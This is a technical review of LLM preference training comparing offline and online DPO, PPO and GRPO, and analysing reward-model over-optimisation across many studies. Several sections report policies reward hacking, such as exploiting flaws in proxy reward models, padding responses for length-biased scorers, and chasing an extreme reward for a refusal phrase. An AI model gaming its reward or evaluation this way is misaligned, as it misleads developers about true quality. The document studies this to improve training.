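Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with DPO and varied only the source of the preference pairs. The stored responses came from UltraFeedback, a dataset written by many models, while the on-policy responses all came from the starting model. The experiment tests whether a model should learn from its own responses, but not whether those responses should be renewed during training.

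Overall, the source of the responses hardly mattered. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the win rate was 27.9 per cent for stored pairs and 27.3 per cent for the model's own. The model's own responses did better on mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 percentage points, while stored responses did better on creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. If this pattern is reliable, on-policy data help least on tasks that have no automatic check. The pattern would also fit the Chatbot Arena exception, as Li and Khashabi point out. But AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, and a three-point difference within one category could easily be due to chance.

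An equal mixture of the two sources, with the same total number of pairs, gave a stronger result of 29.4 per cent. With the Tulu 3 model, the mixture reached 20.6 per cent, compared with 15.2 for the model's own responses and 14.2 for stored ones. Mixing also did best on a second dataset. Variety alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because quality and the win rate both fell when the researchers sampled more randomly from the starting model or prompted it for different answers.

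#### The quality of the preferred response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also used Tulu 3 and had a 27-billion-parameter reward model rank five responses to each prompt. Improving the winner from low quality to the best available raised the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent when the loser was always the worst response. When the winner was always the best response, changing the loser moved the win rate only between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent.

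They then added some on-policy responses as the rejected responses. When the preferred responses were good, making 10 per cent of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent, and 20 per cent did no better. When the preferred responses were poor, the same change added only about two percentage points. A small amount of on-policy data therefore helped, but it did not make up for poor preferred responses.

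These results appear to conflict with Tang and colleagues' failure to improve offline training with responses from a strong policy. A formula from Pan and colleagues offers a partial explanation. If winners and losers are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by

(frequency among winners / frequency among losers)^(1/β).

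The ratio pushes the policy toward warmer letters when a warm letter is paired with a cold one, but not when both letters in every pair are warm, because warmth is then equally common among winners and losers. In Pan and colleagues' data, the responses to a prompt differed widely in quality, whereas Tang and colleagues took both responses from the same strong policy.

#### The model's starting point

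In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave several models two rounds of DPO and tried every order of fresh and stored pairs. Fresh pairs came from the latest policy and stored pairs from UltraFeedback. PairRM, a reward model, labelled both. The table gives length-corrected win rates in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Stored, then stored | Stored, then fresh | Fresh, then stored | Fresh, then fresh |
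|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, which had already been through preference training at Meta, gained most from training on its own responses. Zephyr, which had only been trained to imitate examples, did best when it started with stored pairs and then moved to fresh ones. Phi-2 barely improved whatever it was trained on, and a first round on its own responses made it worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, also did better with stored pairs.

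This agrees with the theory that a model learns little from its own pairs if it rarely writes a good response. Sun and colleagues use the idea to build a test that developers can run before each round. The labeller compares the policy's responses with the stored ones, and the policy trains on whichever kind wins more often. Llama 3's responses won 62 per cent of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40 per cent and Phi-2's 23 per cent. After a round on stored pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66 per cent, and fresh pairs became the better choice. The test failed once, when Zephyr won 58 per cent of comparisons after a round on its own responses but still gained more from stored pairs. When the reward is unverifiable, the labeller's biases also affect the test, so a labeller that favours padding would tip the result towards fresh data for a policy that pads.

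*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar split. Mistral-Base improved more with pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, than with its own pairs. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, did better with their own responses. Both responses in each Qwen pair came from the same model, so the formula about winners and losers cannot fully explain Tang and colleagues' result.

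#### A changed loss

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) challenge the need for fresh responses most directly, in *Humanline*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on open-ended requests with online and offline versions of DPO, GRPO and KTO, a loss that uses single responses labelled good or bad. The same reward model scored all the responses. Online training achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. The gap also appeared with GRPO, a policy-gradient method of the kind that Tang and colleagues left out.

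Two changes to the offline runs made training on the same stored responses perform about as well as online training for all three losses. The first was to set the reference model, after each step, to the policy from the step before. The second was to clip the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss. Updating the reference model accounted for most of the gain. With both changes, offline GRPO trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO.

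The online runs had also updated their reference model, while the ordinary offline runs kept theirs fixed. Some of the original gap may have come from updating the reference model rather than from fresh responses. This difference cannot explain Tang and colleagues' result, because both arms of their experiment used the starting model as a fixed reference.

The method still depends on stored responses that the starting model might plausibly have written. Results were significantly worse on the quarter of the data to which the starting model gave the lowest probability, between 36 and 70 per cent for a typical token. A moving reference model also lets consistent errors in the labels compound. The main comparisons used win rates from an AI judge, without a gold model to measure how much of the gain was real.

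## Simulated-labeller experiments on reward error

With a gold reward model, researchers can check whether a policy's rising score reflects real improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one to measure over-optimisation systematically, and many later studies borrow its design or formulas. Its GPT-3-family models are long out of date, but researchers have since found similar curves with other models and losses.

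### The rise and fall of true quality

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses from a policy. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

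Both ways, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b · log d).

The coefficient a controls the early gain, and b controls how soon the decline sets in. Both depend on the reward model. For example, with invented values of 0.6 for a and 0.2 for b in a reinforcement learning run, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when the KL divergence is 55. It falls to 0.88 at a divergence of 225, and at about 400 the policy is no better than when it started.

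The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10. Reinforcement learning's gold score still peaked slightly higher. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

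One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top response was about a tornado. The proxy scored it much higher than the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top response was about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, but the simulation treats its scores as true quality.

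#### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Random noise in the proxy explains only part of the curve. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected true gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. This kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks, but it never makes the policy worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if the longer letters were always kinder among those that labellers compared, the reward model gives high scores to letters far longer than any it has seen.

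### Larger reward models and more labels

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxies had a smaller *b*, while *a* hardly changed under reinforcement learning. Small changes in *b* have a large effect on the gold score. In the illustration, lowering *b* from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gold score to 3.0 and moves the peak to a divergence of about 400, where the original run had lost all its gains.

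More labels also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Today's reward models start from much stronger language models, so their threshold is probably lower.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and so gained less from training. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

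They also tested the KL penalty separately. At any given divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, so it worked like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that offline DPO also has this problem, even though it does not query a reward model with new responses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 labelled pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven strengths of KL penalty and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. The SLiC loss for a pair is zero once the implicit reward of the preferred response exceeds that of the other response by a set margin.

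Instead of a gold model, this experiment used people to label the pairs and GPT-4 to judge the trained policies against the summaries in the dataset. Some of the measured decline could therefore come from disagreement between GPT-4 and the labellers.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the weakest penalties, most policies peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the dataset and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

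The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the formula's fit is weak evidence that the same process produced these win rates.

#### Where the probability goes

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to the gap in DPO's loss that Song and colleagues exposed with their counterexample. The gap lets probability shift to responses that appear in no pair, and conflicting labels widen it. Suppose one labeller prefers condolences to a list of steps, another prefers the list, and the reference model writes both equally often. The loss is lowest whenever the policy keeps the two equally likely. The policy could write each half the time, or it could almost never write either and put its probability on a reply that nobody has judged. Such conflicts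 should be common when the reward is unverifiable.

This leak appeared in a toy problem small enough to track every possible sequence. A small network was first trained to imitate three examples, then trained on one labelled pair. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences in neither the examples nor the pair, although the amount varied a lot between repeated DPO runs.

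Length was only part of the problem on real summaries, because correcting the loss for length changed the curve without preventing the decline. The implicit reward followed length most closely in the smallest model and under the strongest penalties, which suggests that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest available feature. The usual training statistics would also give developers little warning, since among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate.

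### Retraining the reward model in rounds

If a reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, labelling those responses and retraining it should help. Gao and colleagues worked out by how much, assuming that each new reward model has the same a and b as the last and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. After k rounds covering a total distance d,

gold score = d(a − b · log d + b · log k).

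This implies that k rounds, each stopped at its own peak, gain k times as much as one round. In the illustration, four rounds would reach 5.9, compared with 1.48 for one round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down after some number of rounds, but left finding that number to future work.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and their gold model had 7 billion. Each round had four steps:

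1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model labelled the pairs.
3. The researchers trained a new proxy, always from the same initial checkpoint.
4. They trained a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very light KL penalty.

They scored the policies on 2,000 other instructions and ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one, for which they had the resources for only four.

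#### Old labels and new ones

Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on the latest 1,000 pairs, on all pairs so far, and on a constant-size mixture of pairs from every round. Training on all pairs worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in round two. The constant-size mixture did slightly better than the latest pairs alone.

After the first round of labelling, the policy's gold score fell below zero once divergence exceeded about 200. All three approaches prevented this collapse in round four, when the score stayed positive at high divergence.

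The runs that used only the latest pairs are the best evidence that fresh labels help, since their reward model had no more labels in round four than in round one and still gave a much better policy. These were the runs with four seeds. Pooling combines the effects of freshness and quantity, because the reward model has 4,000 labels by the last round. Quantity may matter unusually much here, since 1,000 comparisons is below the threshold that Gao and colleagues observed. Spending all 4,000 labels on the original model's responses would have helped to separate the two effects.

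Reusing old reward models helped less than reusing old labels. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or weights of all reward models so far was no better overall than using the latest one. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well by round four as pooling the labels.

The gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round, but the full distributions of those scores still drifted apart at high divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

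#### Restarting or carrying on

The safest choice was to start each round from the original model and train it against the improved reward model. Anthropic did the same in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Restarting removes the damage done to the previous policy, but it also loses that policy's progress, which limits how far training can go.

Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from over-optimisation. They over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Runs that used the same constant-size mixture of labels but restarted the policy improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to loss of variety, because a better reward model helps little when the policy produces only a few kinds of response.

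They also tried a compromise, starting each round from a blend of the previous round's first and last weights. These policies improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but blending did not fix the runs that had over-optimised badly.

This result bears on the prediction by Gao and colleagues because distances add up only if each policy continues from the last, and that arrangement worked worst. A 410-million-parameter policy under a very light penalty may be especially prone to collapse, so a larger model trained more cautiously could probably continue for longer.

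### Errors carried from one DPO round to the next

When iterative DPO uses the latest policy as the new reference model, the KL penalty keeps the next round's policy close to what the previous round's policy learned, including its mistakes.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) measured the effect by training Llama 3.2 3B with three rounds of DPO on requests for help. The first round used an existing preference dataset. After each round, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled new responses, and the researchers swapped a fixed share of these labels, chosen at random. The table gives win rates in per cent against the model before DPO, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

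| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The policy was still improving in round three when the labels were clean, but it got worse in that round when a tenth of them were swapped. Its win rate on 1,000 test prompts fell from 61.5 to 59.7 per cent, which could be due to chance, but its win rate on prompts from a different dataset fell from 57.4 to 51.1 per cent. The average score from the reward model also lost most of its earlier gain.

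In theory, random labelling mistakes only shrink the learned margin between the better and worse responses, but a policy trained on a limited number of pairs also learns some of the individual mistakes. Fu and Xue argue that these mistakes accumulate because each round's policy becomes the next round's reference.

The row with 70 per cent of labels swapped is more informative about systematic error, because the labeller prefers the worse response in most pairs. One round did little harm, but each further round did more. A labeller biased only towards padding would probably do less damage, since many of its labels would still be right.

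As a remedy, Fu and Xue use a weighted blend of all the policies so far as the reference model. With a tenth of the labels swapped, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7 to 68.4 per cent. It also raised the win rate with clean labels, from 63.9 to 70.8 per cent, so only part of the benefit comes from resisting noise. When half or more of the labels were wrong, blending did not clearly improve the policy over its starting point.

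Restarting from the original policy, the safest option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, is harder in DPO than in PPO. A restarted PPO policy writes new responses, and the improved reward model scores them. A restarted DPO policy would have to learn from stored pairs, many of them written by later versions of the policy. Tang and colleagues' shuffled-pairs experiment used much the same setup and lost most of the advantage of online training. Developers who use a separate reward model to pick the winners can avoid this problem by retraining that model, returning to the original policy and generating new pairs.

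### Choosing pairs from many samples

Iterative DPO often picks its preferred response from a large batch, on the assumption that a bigger batch contains a better winner. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, argue that it also contains more false positives, meaning bad responses that the scorer accepts. If a share α of responses are good, and the scorer accepts every good response and a share ε of the bad ones, then the share of accepted responses that are bad is

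(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

With ε at 5 per cent, about 5 per cent of accepted responses are bad when half of all responses are good, but nearly half are bad when only one in 20 is good. A response accepted only after many attempts is therefore more likely to be bad than one accepted immediately.

Rao and colleagues checked this on mathematics problems, where an automatic check of the final answer can accept a solution with faulty reasoning. For problems that needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, human experts found faults in 28 per cent of the accepted solutions. This rose to 35 per cent for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49 per cent for those that needed five to eight. Two language models that checked solutions found about half as many faults or fewer.

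More false positives did not always produce a worse policy. With clean labels, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.7 per cent after training with two samples per problem and 20.7 per cent with 16, while Qwen3-4B scored 56.7 per cent with two and 57.8 per cent with 16. When the researchers gave every Llama run the same amount of training, equivalent to 5,000 pairs, the number of samples made almost no difference.

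They then replaced the correct answer to a fifth of the problems with zero. The policy found a solution matching the false answer in 28.1 per cent of cases with 16 samples and 4.3 per cent with two. After four rounds, however, the 16-sample policy scored 19.1 per cent and the two-sample policy 12.7 per cent. Rao and colleagues attribute the two-sample policy's lower score to a shortage of pairs, since two attempts at a hard problem often both fail. Their own method, in which the model corrects a failed attempt after seeing the right answer, ended at 20.4 per cent. It has no direct equivalent for tasks without a right answer to show the model, such as writing a letter of condolence.

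The percentages do not carry over to open-ended tasks either, because extra samples have a different effect there. In mathematics, they bring in harder problems that would otherwise yield no accepted solution. In an open-ended task such as writing a letter, a reward model can always rank one sample above another, so two samples are enough to make a pair, and further samples raise the winner's score.

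For open-ended tasks, the noise formula is a better guide. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the winner of two responses scores 0.8 above average but is really 0.4 better, while the winner of 16 scores 2.5 above average and is really 1.25 better. The overestimate and the real improvement both triple, so a larger batch is still worthwhile if the errors are random. It becomes harmful when the highest scores go to responses that exploit a systematic flaw, as they eventually did in the best-of-n runs of Gao and colleagues.

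### A cautious start before online training

Some developers train offline first and then continue online against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a stronger KL penalty in the offline stage led to more reward hacking online, although it might be expected to make the online stage safer by keeping the policy close to familiar responses. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three penalty strengths, then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models. They measured true quality by accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up how much more the average score grew than accuracy did, was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

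The experiment does not establish that the offline penalty caused this, because the researchers report no repeated runs and the online penalty increased along with the offline one. The measure also divides by the starting scores, so it can become enormous when a starting score is near zero. In the weakest-penalty run, the gap reached about minus three million, and the measure ignores negative gaps.

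The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strong penalty makes the policy's responses less varied, and so easier to push towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. But variety was nearly identical in all three versions before online training, and a proof in the paper's appendix implies that a stronger penalty preserves variety. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that caution in the offline stage does not correct the reward model used in the next stage.

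### The same error in a frozen, retrained or implicit reward

Gao, Rafailov, Wolf and their colleagues used different models, data and measures of quality, so their curves cannot show which kind of reward works best under a given error. To illustrate the differences, suppose the reference model writes a short letter of condolence 50 per cent of the time, a one-page letter 49 per cent and a three-page letter 1 per cent. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1. Most labelled pairs compare a short letter with a one-page letter, so the reward model learns that longer is better and scores the three lengths 0, 1 and 2.

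A frozen reward model keeps this error throughout training. With a KL penalty β of 0.5, the best policy for these scores still raises the average true value from 0.48 to 0.66, because it mostly replaces short letters with one-page ones. With β at 0.25, the best policy writes three-page letters 52 per cent of the time, and the average true value falls to −0.05. The proxy score rises in both cases.

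The training algorithm affects how fast a policy learns to exploit errors in the reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images, giving an extreme reward for one exact refusal phrase. About half of the responses counted as reward hacking after GRPO, and about two-thirds after RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. They attribute the lower rate under GRPO to its division by the standard deviation, which shrinks extreme rewards. This scripted reward is far cruder than a learned one, so the size of the difference may not be the same with learned rewards.

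Retraining the reward model can correct the error, because the policy's drift produces the comparisons that were missing. Only 2 per cent of pairs from the reference model compare a three-page letter with another kind, but half of the policy's pairs do once it writes three-page letters half the time. If labellers mark these pairs correctly, the new scores are 0, 1 and −1, and a policy restarted from the reference model with β at 0.25 writes one-page letters 98 per cent of the time. In this idealised calculation, continuing to train the damaged policy would work just as well. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues show that real policies often fail to recover this way because they have lost too much variety.

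In DPO, the error is part of the policy itself. If the network generalises from length in the same way, a policy trained by offline DPO with β at 0.25 also writes three-page letters 52 per cent of the time. The policy writes no letters during training, so developers would discover the error only when they tested the finished model. New pairs from the trained policy can correct it if the labels are right.

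None of these arrangements would help if the labellers themselves preferred three-page letters. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their gold scores don't capture this kind of error, where labels differ from what people actually want.

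## Full training runs on open-ended tasks

A full training run on real requests has no gold model to measure true quality, so researchers ask people or an AI judge which finished model gives better answers. The results are closer to what developers care about, but harder to interpret.

The most useful of these comparisons is by Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta. They trained one model on one set of chat prompts with one frozen reward model, and varied only the loss and how often the policy generated new responses. Generating new responses made a large difference, while the choice between DPO and GRPO had little effect. Earlier comparisons had similar results but changed several variables at once.

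### PPO against DPO in 2024

In 2024, ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and reinforcement learning, yet DPO and related methods often scored highest on academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO was truly better and why PPO did so poorly on those benchmarks. Lanchantin and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that offline DPO performs worse than online methods such as PPO.

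In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied four ingredients of training: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the unlabelled prompts used to train the policy. PPO beat DPO by at most 2.5 per cent in mathematics and 1.2 per cent in general domains. Good preference data mattered more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 per cent. Larger reward models added up to 5 per cent in mathematics but very little elsewhere, which surprised the researchers. One co-author writes in *RLHF roundup*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, that variants of an algorithm normally differ less than popular preference datasets do.

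Comparing PPO with offline DPO cannot show how much fresh responses contribute, because PPO also uses a separate reward model and a different loss. *DDO-RM* (2026) makes a similar point about its own benchmark. A fair test would use the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses for both methods.

### Online AI feedback and human raters

In 2024, Guo and colleagues compared online DPO with three alternatives. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and a much larger version judged each new pair of responses. Offline DPO instead learned from the human labels already in the datasets. Three human raters scored each response from 1 to 5 and picked the best. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

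| Task | Online DPO won | Tie | Offline DPO won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |

Online training also beat offline training with losses other than DPO's. On summaries, online IPO beat offline IPO by 64.8 per cent to 3.7 per cent, and online SLiC beat offline SLiC by 71.4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. In a four-way comparison on the same task, raters preferred online DPO 58 per cent of the time, offline DPO 7 per cent, RLHF 6 per cent and RLAIF 3 per cent, and the rest were ties.

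These margins are far wider than the one or two per cent between PPO and DPO, but they have several causes. The online policy was trained on its own latest responses, while the offline policy was trained on stored responses, many written by other models. A far larger model also labelled the online policy's responses, and its better labels may have helped. AI labels alone cannot explain the lead, since RLAIF used them too and came last. But RLAIF also used a different training algorithm from online DPO, so we can't attribute the lead to fresh labels from the four-way result.

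Offline DPO's win rate on summaries, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro, dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. The researchers chose which version of each model to show the raters by inspecting outputs and checking win rates on development data. The raters therefore saw each method near its best, and offline DPO did not lose merely because it had trained for too long.

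Prompting the labeller also made it possible to change the reward mid-project. Telling it to prefer shorter responses cut the policy's average response length from about 120 tokens to about 40, and quality stayed above the starting model's. Making the same change with a frozen reward model would require training a new one. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), which proposes training on an AI judge's scores instead of its choices between responses, reports better results than both online RLHF and online DPO-type methods.

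### One reward model, five ways to train

The Meta experiment comes close to the fair test that *DDO-RM* describes. Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The prompts were 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, a frozen public reward model, scored the responses. Training lasted up to 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes over the prompts.

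The same reward model also chose the offline pairs, so the offline run lacked only fresh responses. The reward model was never trained on anyone's judgement of the new responses, so no run had fresh labels in the stricter sense.

Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, which has harder requests. All scores are percentages.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) |
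|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 61.1 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 59.4 |
| DPO, new responses every 5 steps | 58.5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 83.1 | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 | 55.0 |

The headings of two of these columns appear to be swapped in the paper, judging by the format of the error bars and a later table that repeats the GPT-4o scores. The same error seems to affect the paper's summary, which gives online DPO's average advantage over offline DPO as 56.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.6 per cent on Arena-Hard. With the headings corrected, the figures are about 58 and 44 per cent.

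#### Fresh responses

Offline DPO improved scores less than half as much as online DPO in every column, and only a quarter as much on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge. Online DPO's scores were 1.3 to 1.6 times offline DPO's. Liu and colleagues found the same range in *Humanline*, with a different reward model and different prompts. They also matched the online and offline arms closely, taking the best and worst of eight responses and using the same prompts and reward model as for the stored pairs. However, both groups started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained on preferences, and models of this kind gained most from their own responses in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

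Replacing the responses every five or ten steps worked nearly as well as replacing them at every step. The one poor result was a score of 43.0 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. The other judge scored the same model almost level with online DPO.

Waiting 100 steps, however, made training on open-ended requests too unstable to use, although the same interval produced the best score on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The kind of reward may not be the cause. On open-ended requests, 100 steps cover the whole set of prompts three times, and those runs used a tenth of the math runs' KL penalty and never updated the reference model.

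More rounds of training do not always help. In Fu and Xue's three-round experiment, the length-corrected win rate of ordinary iterative DPO against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7 per cent in round two to 23.4 per cent in round three. Using a simple average of the earlier models as the reference prevented this fall and raised the win rate to 31.6 per cent, while Fu and Xue's weighted blend raised it to 38.8 per cent. Meta's open-ended runs used the original model as the reference throughout, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint afterwards, so a late decline would not appear in the table.

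#### DPO and GRPO

Online DPO scored higher than GRPO in three of the four columns. On Arena-Hard, which method scored higher depended on the judge. The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are between 1 and 1.7 points, and scores could easily vary by more than that between training runs, but the paper reports no repeated runs. These results justify only the conclusion that the two methods performed about equally well with this reward model.

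DPO training often diverged suddenly. This happened less often when the researchers raised epsilon, a small constant in the optimiser that damps updates when gradients are close to zero. GRPO was less stable with its original division by response length. The researchers ran GRPO strictly on-policy, so the experiment does not show how well it works on responses generated five or ten training steps earlier.

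### Longer answers and weaker mathematics

Responses to open-ended requests grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's bias towards longer responses. They chose the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward, rather than changing the reward used in training. This selects a model that pads its responses less, but the policy still learned to pad during part of its training.

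Training on the reward model alone also lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent, although the training did not target mathematics. The table shows the results of combining chat prompts with mathematics problems that a program could check. All runs used online DPO, and the chat scores come from GPT-4o as judge.

| Model and training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
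| 8B, none | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| 8B, chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| 8B, mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| 8B, mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| 8B, chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| 8B, both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| 70B, none | 67.2 | 43.5 | 56.4 |

Adding a chat stage after the mathematics stage left the model worse at mathematics than it had been before the mathematics stage. Training on both together kept nearly all of the mathematics gain and did slightly better on chat than chat training alone. The researchers suggest that checkable problems help because the chat benchmarks include mathematics and coding questions. More chat data may also have helped two of the combined runs, which used 50,000 and 100,000 chat samples. But training on mathematics after chat also raised the chat scores, and extra chat data cannot explain that gain because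 the run added no chat prompts to the original 1,000.

Offline training can also cause the loss in mathematics, so fresh responses don't explain it. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026), offline DPO on general preference pairs lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 46.3 to 38.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 28.1 to 21.8 per cent for Mistral 7B. The common factor is a reward that measures how much people or AI judges like an answer and includes nothing to protect accuracy. Developers training a model for an open-ended task can still include some checkable problems in the training mix and watch for this kind of damage.

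### Why AI-judged scores may be too high

In the last table, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 chat prompts beats a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family by 19 points on AlpacaEval 2 but solves about half as many mathematics problems. The smaller model may be better at everyday chat, but its lead could also arise if the reward model and the benchmark's judge give high scores to some of the same kinds of responses.

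Reward models and the chat models used as judges are likely to share biases because both are trained on the same kind of preferences, expressed by people or AI judges. If raters favor a confident tone or tidy headings, both can learn to favor them too. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, and Arena-Hard can also correct for some features of style, but neither can correct for a bias that nobody has measured.

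Such a bias does not cancel out when researchers compare two training methods. Suppose the reward model and the judge both add a point to any letter of condolence with headings. Offline training improves the policy's letters by half a point, and the policy seldom uses headings. Online training produces the same real improvement, but because the reward model keeps scoring the policy's new letters, the policy also learns to put headings in every one. The judge then scores the online policy about a point higher, although its letters are no better. The measured advantage of online training could therefore come partly from finding features that the scorer overrates.

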